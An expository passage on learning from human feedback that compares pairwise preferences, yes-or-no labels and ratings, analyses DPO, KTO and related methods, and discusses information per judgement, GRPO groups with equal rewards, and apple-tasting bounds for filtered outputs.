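A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The reward model learns these scores by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

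Pairwise preferences depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant c to both changes nothing: (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Two excellent answers with scores of 9 and 8 produce the same preferences as two harmful ones with scores of −8 and −9. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one question may not mean the same as a score of 3 on another.

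Pairwise preferences show which answers are better than others, but not whether any of them is acceptable. Like a constant shift in the scores, this is harmless if the learner must always answer. It matters if the learner may decline, or if a product generates several candidates and shows the one with the highest score. If all the candidates recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, the product still shows one of them.

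Comparisons also reveal the size of the gap between two answers' scores only when people disagree about which is better. If 73% of people prefer the first answer, the model infers a gap of one point. If everyone prefers it, a wider gap always fits the data better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

### Raters with different thresholds

Suppose three drafts have quality scores of 2, 5 and 9. A lenient rater approves any draft that scores 4 or more, and a strict rater approves only those that score 8 or more.

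| Quality of draft | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Approval with equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | 0% |
| 5 | Yes | No | 50% |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The lenient rater gives the same label to the drafts of quality 5 and 9, and the strict rater gives the same label to those of quality 2 and 5. Averaging the labels from both kinds of rater recovers the full ranking. Either rater alone could have produced that ranking by comparing the drafts in pairs, but the comparisons wouldn't show that the strict rater finds only one draft acceptable.

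A draft's approval rate is the share of raters whose threshold it meets, and a learner trained on these labels maximises that share. The gaps between approval rates therefore depend on who the raters are. If 90% of them are lenient, the three drafts get 0%, 90% and 100%. The drafts keep the same ranking, but the reward for improving a draft from 5 to 9 falls from 50 percentage points to 10.

Averaging can fail in several ways:

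- No rater's threshold lies between two drafts. Drafts of quality 5 and 7 both get 50% here, and if every rater were lenient, the drafts of quality 5 and 9 would tie at 100%.
- Different raters see different drafts. If lenient raters judge a draft of quality 5 and strict ones judge a draft of quality 7, the worse draft gets 100% and the better one 0%. This could happen if specialists review the technical answers and general staff review the rest.
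- Raters disagree about what makes a draft good. If half approve only short drafts and half approve only long ones, both kinds get 50%, and no ranking suits everyone.

Assigning drafts to raters at random prevents the second failure. A team can also estimate each rater's strictness from their approval rate if all raters see a similar mix of drafts.

If raters' thresholds vary smoothly around some typical value t, the chance that a rater approves a draft of quality r is roughly σ(r − t). A yes-or-no label then works like a comparison with an imaginary draft of quality t, which provides the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack.

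### How DPO learns from pairs

A reward model can learn from either kind of label, but some methods train the learner directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does this with pairs. It starts from the formula for the ideal end point of training, in which the reward reweights the reference model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

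Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. As Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, explain, DPO avoids the problem by comparing two answers to the same prompt, because Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. The resulting loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

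The lack of a zero point also affects how likely the model is to give the preferred answer. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that DPO can reduce this loss while making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. If the preferred answer falls to half its former probability and the rejected one to a twentieth, their ratio improves tenfold. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. SLIME adds a separate term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, and they report better benchmark results than DPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

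### How KTO learns from single labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each output, so it can use unpaired feedback, as PMPO can. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive as the gain or loss grows, and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

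KTO applies this idea in four steps:

1. It calculates an implied reward for the output, r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). This is positive if the learner has become more likely than the reference model to produce the output.
2. It estimates a reference point z₀, which is the average implied reward of the learner's own outputs, or KL(π ‖ π_ref). Generating fresh outputs would be slow, so the software matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the same batch. It averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero.
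3. It gives a desirable output the value λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) and an undesirable one the value λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)).
4. It adjusts the learner to increase these values, treating z₀ as fixed during each update.

The reference point, z₀, resembles a baseline, but it measures how far the learner has moved from the reference model rather than how good its outputs are. The label alone determines whether training makes an output more or less likely. If the learner makes desirable outputs more likely through a crude change that moves it far from the reference model, z₀ also rises and the gain disappears. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the learner must therefore learn what makes an output desirable.

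The push is proportional to σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))). It is greatest when r equals the reference point z₀ and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. At β = 0.1, it falls to 18% of its maximum when r is 30 away from z₀, and to less than 3% when r is 50 away.

The separate weights, λ_D and λ_U, compensate for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight on desirable outputs is 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. In the running example, with 70 thumbs-up, 120 thumbs-down and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between about 1.7 and 2.6. The weights don't correct for users praising some styles more readily than others. KTO also has no category for unflagged answers, so the team must either discard all 810 of them or label them by some other rule.

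### How KTO compares with DPO

In their main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three sets of human preferences. They gave DPO the pairs. For KTO, they split each pair into two examples and labelled the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with reference answers from the data.

KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size when they followed ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. Without fine-tuning first, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without fine-tuning also produced much longer answers, some of which contained entire invented conversations.

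Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from GPT-4. The results on five benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Reading questions (TydiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
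| KTO, both answers from each pair | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 |

KTO did much better than DPO in arithmetic and reasoning and slightly better in knowledge and programming, but it did worse on TydiQA when it used both answers in each pair. In a separate test with another model, people preferred KTO's answer to a reference answer in 73% of 214 comparisons, compared with 62% for DPO.

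To test unbalanced data, the researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, leaving as few as one for every ten undesirable ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. This is good evidence that KTO works despite a shortage of positive labels, but the test doesn't cover selection bias, because users don't withhold praise at random.

These experiments also didn't use yes-or-no labels from people. "Desirable" meant only that an answer had won its comparison, so if both answers were bad, KTO trained the model to produce the less bad one. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way of converting comparisons into labels naive. Their results show that KTO's loss function works well on preference data, but not whether people's yes-or-no judgements are more useful than their comparisons.

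### Noise and contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO did well partly because it ignores bad data. If an example labelled desirable has a very low implied reward, the label may be a mistake, and KTO learns little from it because the update shrinks as the implied reward gets very low. They acknowledge that KTO also learns little from correct examples that are hard to learn, so it may miss part of what people want. They suggest a smaller β and longer training to reduce this risk, and expect DPO to work better when preferences contain little noise or contradiction.

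Their other argument concerns people who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters, more than half, prefers answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. At DPO's optimum, the ratio of A's probability to B's is

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the reference model's ratio of A to B by about 58. It therefore still favours B, the minority's answer, if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to give B as A. But a KTO update always moves the learner towards the majority's answer if the two weights are equal.

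DPO also moves towards the majority, which narrows the contrast with KTO. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, DPO's optimum would give A 98% of the time. But DPO stops at a fixed ratio, while KTO keeps pushing in the same direction, though more and more weakly. KTO's continued push helps if the minority labels are errors. If they reflect a real difference in taste, KTO will tend to erase it, which Ethayarajh and colleagues note conflicts with many theories of fairness.

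The KTO paper describes this result as an advantage when preferences are intransitive, meaning people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But its proof covers only two answers, and a cycle needs at least three. In a balanced cycle, each answer wins once and loses once. With equal weights, KTO's upward and downward pushes on each answer cancel, and a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, so neither method has an obvious advantage.

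### Later tests and alternatives

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a 2025 method, trains the learner to classify responses as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using its implied reward as the prediction and cross-entropy as the loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this loss is an upper bound on DPO's, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss without needing preference pairs. Cross-entropy keeps making large updates on examples that the learner gets badly wrong, so BCO should learn more than KTO from difficult examples, but also more from mislabelled ones.

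Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a version of KTO with a logarithmic loss similar to BCO's. It scored 42.5% in arithmetic and 43.2% in reasoning, compared with 53.5% and 52.6% for standard KTO. Letting the training push fade, as standard KTO does, therefore helped on that data set, though BCO might do better with cleaner labels.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues informally that KTO works because it gives more weight to losses, and that a negative label is more informative than a positive one. The experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues don't support this explanation. KTO weights both labels equally by default, and they usually got the best results with slightly more weight on desirable examples. Halving λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, cut the reasoning score from 52.6% to 30.5%, while doubling it cut the score only to 45.3%. Ethayarajh and colleagues do suggest that a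 task such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on failures.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, also found that desirable examples helped more. They adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it word by word. They replaced KTO's reference point with the batch's average implied reward, which needs no extra computation. An automatic judge rated the trained model's output above the original's in 66% of comparisons on one data set and 62% on another.

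A single label on a long output also doesn't show which part was wrong. A program with four functions may fail because of one wrong line, and KTO then makes all four functions less likely. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested each function separately and added the resulting yes-or-no labels to KTO. On the hardest programming benchmarks, this improved on standard KTO by a relative 8–12% for two small models, from a low starting point. The smaller model originally solved only 5.4% of the problems in BigCodeBench Hard, so its absolute gain there was probably less than one percentage point. Results were worse when the labels came from a language model instead of tests, because the model reported too many faults.

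Wang and colleagues' method, UNA, can learn from scores, yes-or-no labels or pairs. It trains the learner so that its implied reward matches the score a person gave, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. It removes Z(x) by assuming that Z(x) equals 1. The researchers report better results than with DPO or KTO. Under this assumption, however, the learner can't match some sets of scores. If people approve every possible answer to a question, the learner would have to make all of them more likely, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 1.

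### Ties, "both bad" and graded ratings

Many comparison tasks force people to pick a winner even when they see no difference. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 think A is better, 10 think B is better and 50 see a tie. If the team discards the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining comparisons, and the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores of A and B is 1.39. If people must choose and those who see a tie pick at random, A wins 65%, and the gap is 0.62. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that such forced choices distort the strength of preference that a reward model learns.

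A better approach is to let people report ties and include them in the model. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which is about teaching robots, adds an "About Equal" option and a parameter for the smallest difference people can perceive. When that parameter is zero, the model reduces to the standard one.

A tie still doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are bad, as Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, observed when people compared translations. The remedy is to let people reject both. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that the HelpSteer2-Preference data set had such an option, "Neither response is valid", but its creators discarded those examples before training. Rho and Lee use them instead. They treat rejection as one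 more choice with a score fixed at 0, so the chance that a person chooses answer i is

exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j))

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything. A positive score now means that an answer is better than nothing. With only one answer on offer, the formula reduces to σ(R), so a yes-or-no label is the simplest case of the same model. Two pairs with equal gaps show what the extra option adds:

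| Scores of the two answers | Chooses the first | Chooses the second | Rejects both | Chooses the first if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 88.1% |
| −2 and −4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% | 88.1% |

In Rho and Lee's experiments, a system that always showed its highest-scoring candidate gave more than twice as many unacceptable answers when it chose from 32 candidates as when it generated only one. Withholding answers that scored below a threshold cut these failures by 70%.

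They also warn against balancing the data. If annotators see one answer at a time and reject 40%, and the team resamples the data so that half are rejections, every score falls by about 0.41. An answer that 57% of people would accept then appears to have only a 47% chance of being accepted. The ranking is unaffected, but the zero point is wrong. Meta's reward model for love reactions has the same problem, because the researchers had raised the share of responses with hearts in its training data.

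Graded ratings are another way to reduce ties. A five-point scale in effect combines four yes-or-no questions, each with a higher threshold than the last, but it helps only if people use the whole scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that about 80% of a language model's answers scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

Language models used as judges also often give different answers the same rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 such judges rate both answers in each of 5,000 pairs. Qwen2.5 70B, one of the most consistent judges, gave both answers the same rating in about 52% of pairs on a five-point scale and 44% on a ten-point scale. Averaging over the probabilities that the judge assigned to each rating gave finer scores, but this isn't possible with human raters.

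A team can also combine comparisons with ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare and rate 150 Chinese paintings. The researchers used the comparisons to order the paintings, and fixed the scale with paintings on which the experts' ratings closely agreed. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores then gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 when the scale wasn't fixed this way.

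### Are comparisons easier and more reliable?

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual argument for comparisons, which is that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two answers. Most tests of this claim compare preferences with numerical ratings or detailed lists of errors, so they are only indirect evidence about yes-or-no labels, which may be as easy to give as preferences.

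Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person either gave numerical answers or saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger or better one. The researchers converted the numerical answers into pairwise choices so they could compare the two methods. For the tasks on taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, they measured error as disagreement between people.

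| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| People's ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
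| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items in pairs was more accurate and took less total time in every task, but people who compared gave only about half as many answers. Per answer, comparing was much faster for spelling and distances, about equally fast for piano notes, and slower for taglines, circles and search results. Its accuracy advantage was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing.

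In studies of translation, raters agreed about as much when they judged translations one at a time as when they compared pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 students rate translations on a five-point scale and 14 others choose the better of two. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators either mark every error in one translation at a time or choose the better of two. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement. The table uses different measures of agreement for paintings and translations, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

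| Study | Material | Agreement, comparing | Agreement, judging singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | German–English translations | 0.239 | 0.231 |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese–English translations | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| Song and colleagues | English–German translations | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese paintings | 0.795 | 0.697 |

Kreutzer and colleagues raised the agreement between students' ratings to 0.282 by adjusting for how harsh each student was and how widely they spread their scores. No such adjustment exists for comparisons. Students found comparing translations only slightly easier than rating them, scoring the two tasks 5.7 and 4.8 for ease on a ten-point scale. Reward models trained on the adjusted ratings predicted translation quality better than those trained on the comparisons.

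In the study by Song and colleagues, choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors. But agreement was highest, at 0.251 and 0.359, when translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing an alternative, and a team could show one while still asking for a separate verdict on each output.

Comparisons had a clearer advantage for paintings, and it tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. How much time comparisons save also seems to depend on the task. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a handful of people took 8–14 seconds to compare two artworks and 25–29 seconds to rate one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the time eight people took did not differ significantly between the two methods,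 probably because they spent much of it reading the captions, but they agreed more when comparing.

People may also judge different things in the two formats. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons of the same pairs of chatbot answers, and the two disagreed in 58% of cases. This includes pairs that tied in only one format, and the disagreements were mostly over answers of similar quality. Still, annotators sometimes rated answers packed with information higher but preferred more accurate ones when comparing.

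The feedback format used for evaluation can determine which system appears better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. One reward model was trained on comparisons and the other on ratings. When people judged the results by comparing answers, the win rate was 11.2 points above the original model's for the comparison-trained system and 5.3 points above it for the ratings-trained system. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

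## What each judgement costs and how much it teaches

People can judge only a small part of what a learner produces, whichever feedback format a team chooses. How much a judgement teaches depends on how uncertain the team was about the result beforehand and whether the training method can use it.

### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If an answer has probability q of being good, the entropy is

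H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

In the running example q is 0.7, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces the entropy. A reliable person's judgement of the answer removes all the uncertainty, so it provides the full 0.88 bits.

A button provides less. With only a thumbs-down button, 12% of answers get a flag and are certainly bad. The other 88% have an 80% chance of being good, which leaves 0.73 bits of uncertainty about each. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64 bits, so the button provides about 0.24 bits per answer. The same calculation for other buttons and other habits gives:

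| Feedback | Users flag 10% of good and 40% of bad answers | 20% of each | 40% of good and 10% of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up only | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Thumbs-down only | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Both buttons | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| A reliable person judges every answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For the users in the running example, inviting complaints is about six times as informative as inviting praise. Inviting praise would be more informative if users praised much more readily than they complained. If they did both equally readily, inviting complaints would still be slightly more informative, because bad answers are rarer and finding one removes more uncertainty.

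Suppose a judgement takes 30 seconds, about as long as people took to rate an artwork in one of the studies described earlier. By the figures above, a reviewer then provides about 106 bits an hour. The thumbs-down button provides the same amount from about 440 answers, and the team pays nothing for it.

But the calculation assumes that the team knows the reaction rates and that they are the same for every kind of answer. When users praised the chatty style more readily than the accurate one, each thumbs-up still gave information about the answer it marked, but training favoured the worse style. Bits measure how much a team could learn from feedback, and its training method may learn less than that.

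Judgements also become less informative as the learner improves. Once 99% of answers are good, a reliable judgement of a random answer provides only 0.08 bits of information on average.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a fault affects a share p of answers, and a perfect reviewer checks n independent answers. The chance that she finds no fault is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

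(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 answers without a fault, the true fault rate could therefore still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 faulty answers a day for a chatbot that gives a million.

If the reviewer catches only a share d of faults, each answer has a probability of d · p of getting a flag, and the bound becomes 3/(d · n). For a reviewer who catches half of them, it is 6/n:

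| Answers checked without a flag | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

If users complain about 40% of bad answers, the bound is 7.5/n. If d is unknown and could be close to zero, the absence of flags gives no useful bound. A team also can't assume d stays constant, because people miss more faults when faults are rare.

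The answers must be independent too. If a fault depends on the question and the 1,000 answers cover only 50 questions, the effective n is closer to 50 and the bound is about 6%.

### When a whole group passes or fails

An automatic verifier can judge every answer with few resources, but the learner still has to generate them. In GRPO, if all the answers in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards have no effect on the learner.

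*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact size of GRPO's update. When k of the G answers in a group pass, the update moves the learner towards the passing answers and away from the failing ones with strength √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, this is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when none or all do.

If each answer passes with probability p, the chance of a group in which all the rewards are equal is

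p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one answer passes | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The waste is large in practice. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. The model was right all eight times or wrong all eight times on 51.4% of them. Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems. Such groups may still have some effect. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the penalty for moving away from the reference model still pulls the learner back toward it.

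The formula also applies to human labels. If people marked each of eight answers to a hard question yes or no, with p = 0.05, there would be a 66% chance that their labels produced no reward-driven update. Comparisons or graded ratings could still rank the eight answers, but training would then reward the least bad one.

### Getting more from the same computing budget

One remedy is to generate more answers to questions that rarely produce a mixed group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number needed for at least one pass and one fail as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 answers at p = 0.5, 20 at p = 0.05 and 100 at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 answers at p = 0.5, but 69 at p = 0.05, to achieve 95% of the average update that a very large group would give. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore generates more answers for harder questions.

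*DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular alternative called dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which all the rewards are equal and keeps generating answers until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. *DAPO* reports that this reached the same performance faster, but counting only training steps overstates the gain, because generating the discarded answers also takes computing time. *Reinforce-Ada* argues that dynamic sampling also shifts training towards questions of medium difficulty, because the hardest questions are the most likely to be discarded. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports one set of experiments in which dynamic sampling increased the computing required and held back accuracy after about step 75.

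*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds the objection that on hard questions dynamic sampling increases the average penalty for a wrong answer far more than the average reward for a correct one. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, about 70% of wrong answers are in groups where every answer failed, so they receive no penalty. Discarding those groups makes the average penalty per wrong answer about 3.3 times as large. The advantages within every mixed group still add up to zero, so this matters less than it may seem.

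Other methods change the question or the baseline. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the learner the beginning of a known solution, which makes a hard problem easier until some attempts pass. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* generates one answer per question instead of a group, and less often chooses questions that the learner nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Koyluoglu's method tries to predict which questions will produce mixed groups. It sorts the questions into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and estimates how varied the rewards in each bin currently are. At each step it draws a random value from its estimate for each bin and picks a question from the bin with the highest draw. Its estimates for bins it hasn't used for a while become more uncertain, so it eventually tries those bins again.

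The method removed 55–96% of the uninformative groups. Accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% with randomly chosen questions. At the same settings, DAPO needed 2.1 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy. These savings don't account for the sorting, which took eight answers to each of 37,970 problems, or about 304,000 answers. The largest training runs generated only 32,000 answers, so the method saves computing time overall only if a team reuses the sorting results for many runs or already has them.

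### Which outputs deserve a human look

People's time is scarcer than a verifier's, so it makes sense to ask them to judge the outputs whose quality is most uncertain. In the running example, a reliable judgement provides 0.47 bits of information on an easy question, where 90% of answers are good, and one bit on a hard question, where 50% are good.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this idea to robots that learn from human demonstrations. A demonstration usually shows some aspects of the task better than others. Their robot identifies the aspects that remain unclear, asks the person to compare behaviours that differ in those aspects, and explains what to look for. In simulation, these targeted questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations both helped, and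 each made the other more effective.

Outputs chosen this way are not a random sample, so selection bias is a problem here too. The uncertainty estimate may also be wrong, and nobody will find out unless someone checks the outputs that the system is confident about.

### Apple tasting

Unchecked confidence does the most harm when the system hides the outputs it predicts will be bad. Users of GitHub Copilot, for example, never saw the suggestions its filter hid, so they could not show that any of them would have been useful.

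Computer scientists call this kind of problem apple tasting. A learner sees a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users notice spam in the inbox but rarely check the spam folder for genuine messages.

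Suppose the chatbot company hides any kind of answer that has been good less than half the time. A new kind is in fact good 60% of the time, and the company tries it five times. There is a 32% chance that two or fewer of the five will be good. If that happens, the filter hides every later answer of this kind, so the company gets no new evidence about it and the estimate never changes. If the company had wrongly accepted a bad kind of answer, further feedback would have corrected the mistake.

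Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that this can happen even to a learner that keeps updating on everything it accepts. In their example, one kind of item makes up a tenth of the stream and has nothing in common with the rest, so the learner can't infer its value from other items. If its true value is only slightly above the threshold, there is a fixed chance that noise in the initial data will push the estimate below it. The expected loss then grows in proportion to time.

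### Accepting some rejects at random

Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied apple tasting, proposed accepting some rejected items at random. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, describe one version, which tastes an apple that looks bad with probability

√((m + 1) / t)

where m is the number of mistakes found so far and t is the number of apples tasted. After three mistakes in 100 tastings, the learner tastes 20% of the apples it would otherwise discard. After three in 10,000, it tastes 2%.

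In the chatbot example, showing 2% of the next 1,000 hidden answers would add 20 trials, of which about 12 would be good. Adding the two successes from the original five trials makes 14 out of 25, or 56%, so the filter would start showing this kind of answer again. If the answers had been bad, users would have seen about 20 bad answers. Where a bad answer could do harm, the company could send the random picks to a paid reviewer instead.

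Brantley and colleagues use apple tasting to decide when to consult an expert. A cheap source, such as a dictionary, labels each word in a text, and a classifier predicts whether an expert would disagree. The system consults the expert only when the classifier predicts disagreement, so without random checks, wrong labels that the classifier accepts would never be found. On three language tasks, the method needed far fewer expert labels to reach similar or better accuracy, although the experts were simulated. A team that uses a language model as a cheap judge and people as the experts faces the same problem.

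Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering in which random acceptance did worse than trusting the current model. Their own method adds a margin to each estimate and accepts the item if the total is above the threshold. The margin is larger for items unlike those the learner has seen, so the learner tries unfamiliar items and soon stops trying familiar bad ones. Halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds with this method, and about eight times as many with a learner that collects all its data at the start.

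### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Helmbold and colleagues also found a general bound. Take a learner that sees the truth about every apple, and suppose it tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. A version that sees the truth only about the apples it tastes can keep its expected mistakes over T apples to

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

With M₊ = 5, M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000, the limit rises from 9 mistakes to 405. For a million apples it is 4,005, so as a share of all apples the limit still falls, from about 4% to 0.4%. Only M₋ is multiplied, because the learner gets no feedback when it wrongly discards an apple.

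Raman and colleagues showed that, when some rule in the set the learner considers fits every label, the unavoidable number of mistakes over T apples stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. The direction of the feedback can make a large difference. If every kind of apple except one is good, the learner can taste everything and make at most one mistake. If only one kind is good, tasting everything could mean a mistake on almost every apple, while discarding everything would miss the good kind every time. One solution is to taste a kind only after discarding it √T times. Over 10,000 apples, at most 100 kinds can appear 100 times each, so the learner tastes at most about 100 rotten apples and misses at most about 100 good ones.

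This strategy is deterministic, meaning it uses no randomness. Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that deterministic learners can succeed in general. However, they make more mistakes than random learners when labels contain errors. If even the best available rule makes k mistakes, a random learner's mistakes grow roughly like k + √T on the harder problems, and a deterministic learner's like √(k · T). For k = 100 and T = 10,000, that is 200 against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Since people do mislabel outputs, this is an argument for random checks.

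A team with a stored log of outputs can also benefit from choosing which to examine next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, found that this choice adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes keep growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Choosing the order doesn't help with every problem. When only one kind of apple is good, mistakes still grow like the square root of the number of items, and with noisy labels no better rate is possible in general.

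All these bounds describe the worst case, in which an opponent picks the apples or their labels to cause as many mistakes as possible. Ordinary users don't do this, so a real system may do much better, as the spam study suggests.

### Paying to see a reward

In apple tasting, the learner has to accept an item to learn about it. In active reinforcement learning, it can take any action and then decide whether to pay a fee to see the reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where measuring a patient's outcome requires expensive tests. Testing doesn't change whether the patient recovers, so rewards the learner never sees still count towards its goal.

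In the simplest case, where the learner repeatedly chooses between a few options, the best plan is to ask for human judgements for a while and then stop for good. This is because a learner that doesn't ask knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use anything it learns. Suppose one of a chatbot's two answer styles gives 10 more good answers per 100 than the other. Identifying the better style could gain 1,000 good answers if the chatbot has 10,000 left to give, but only one if it has 10 left.

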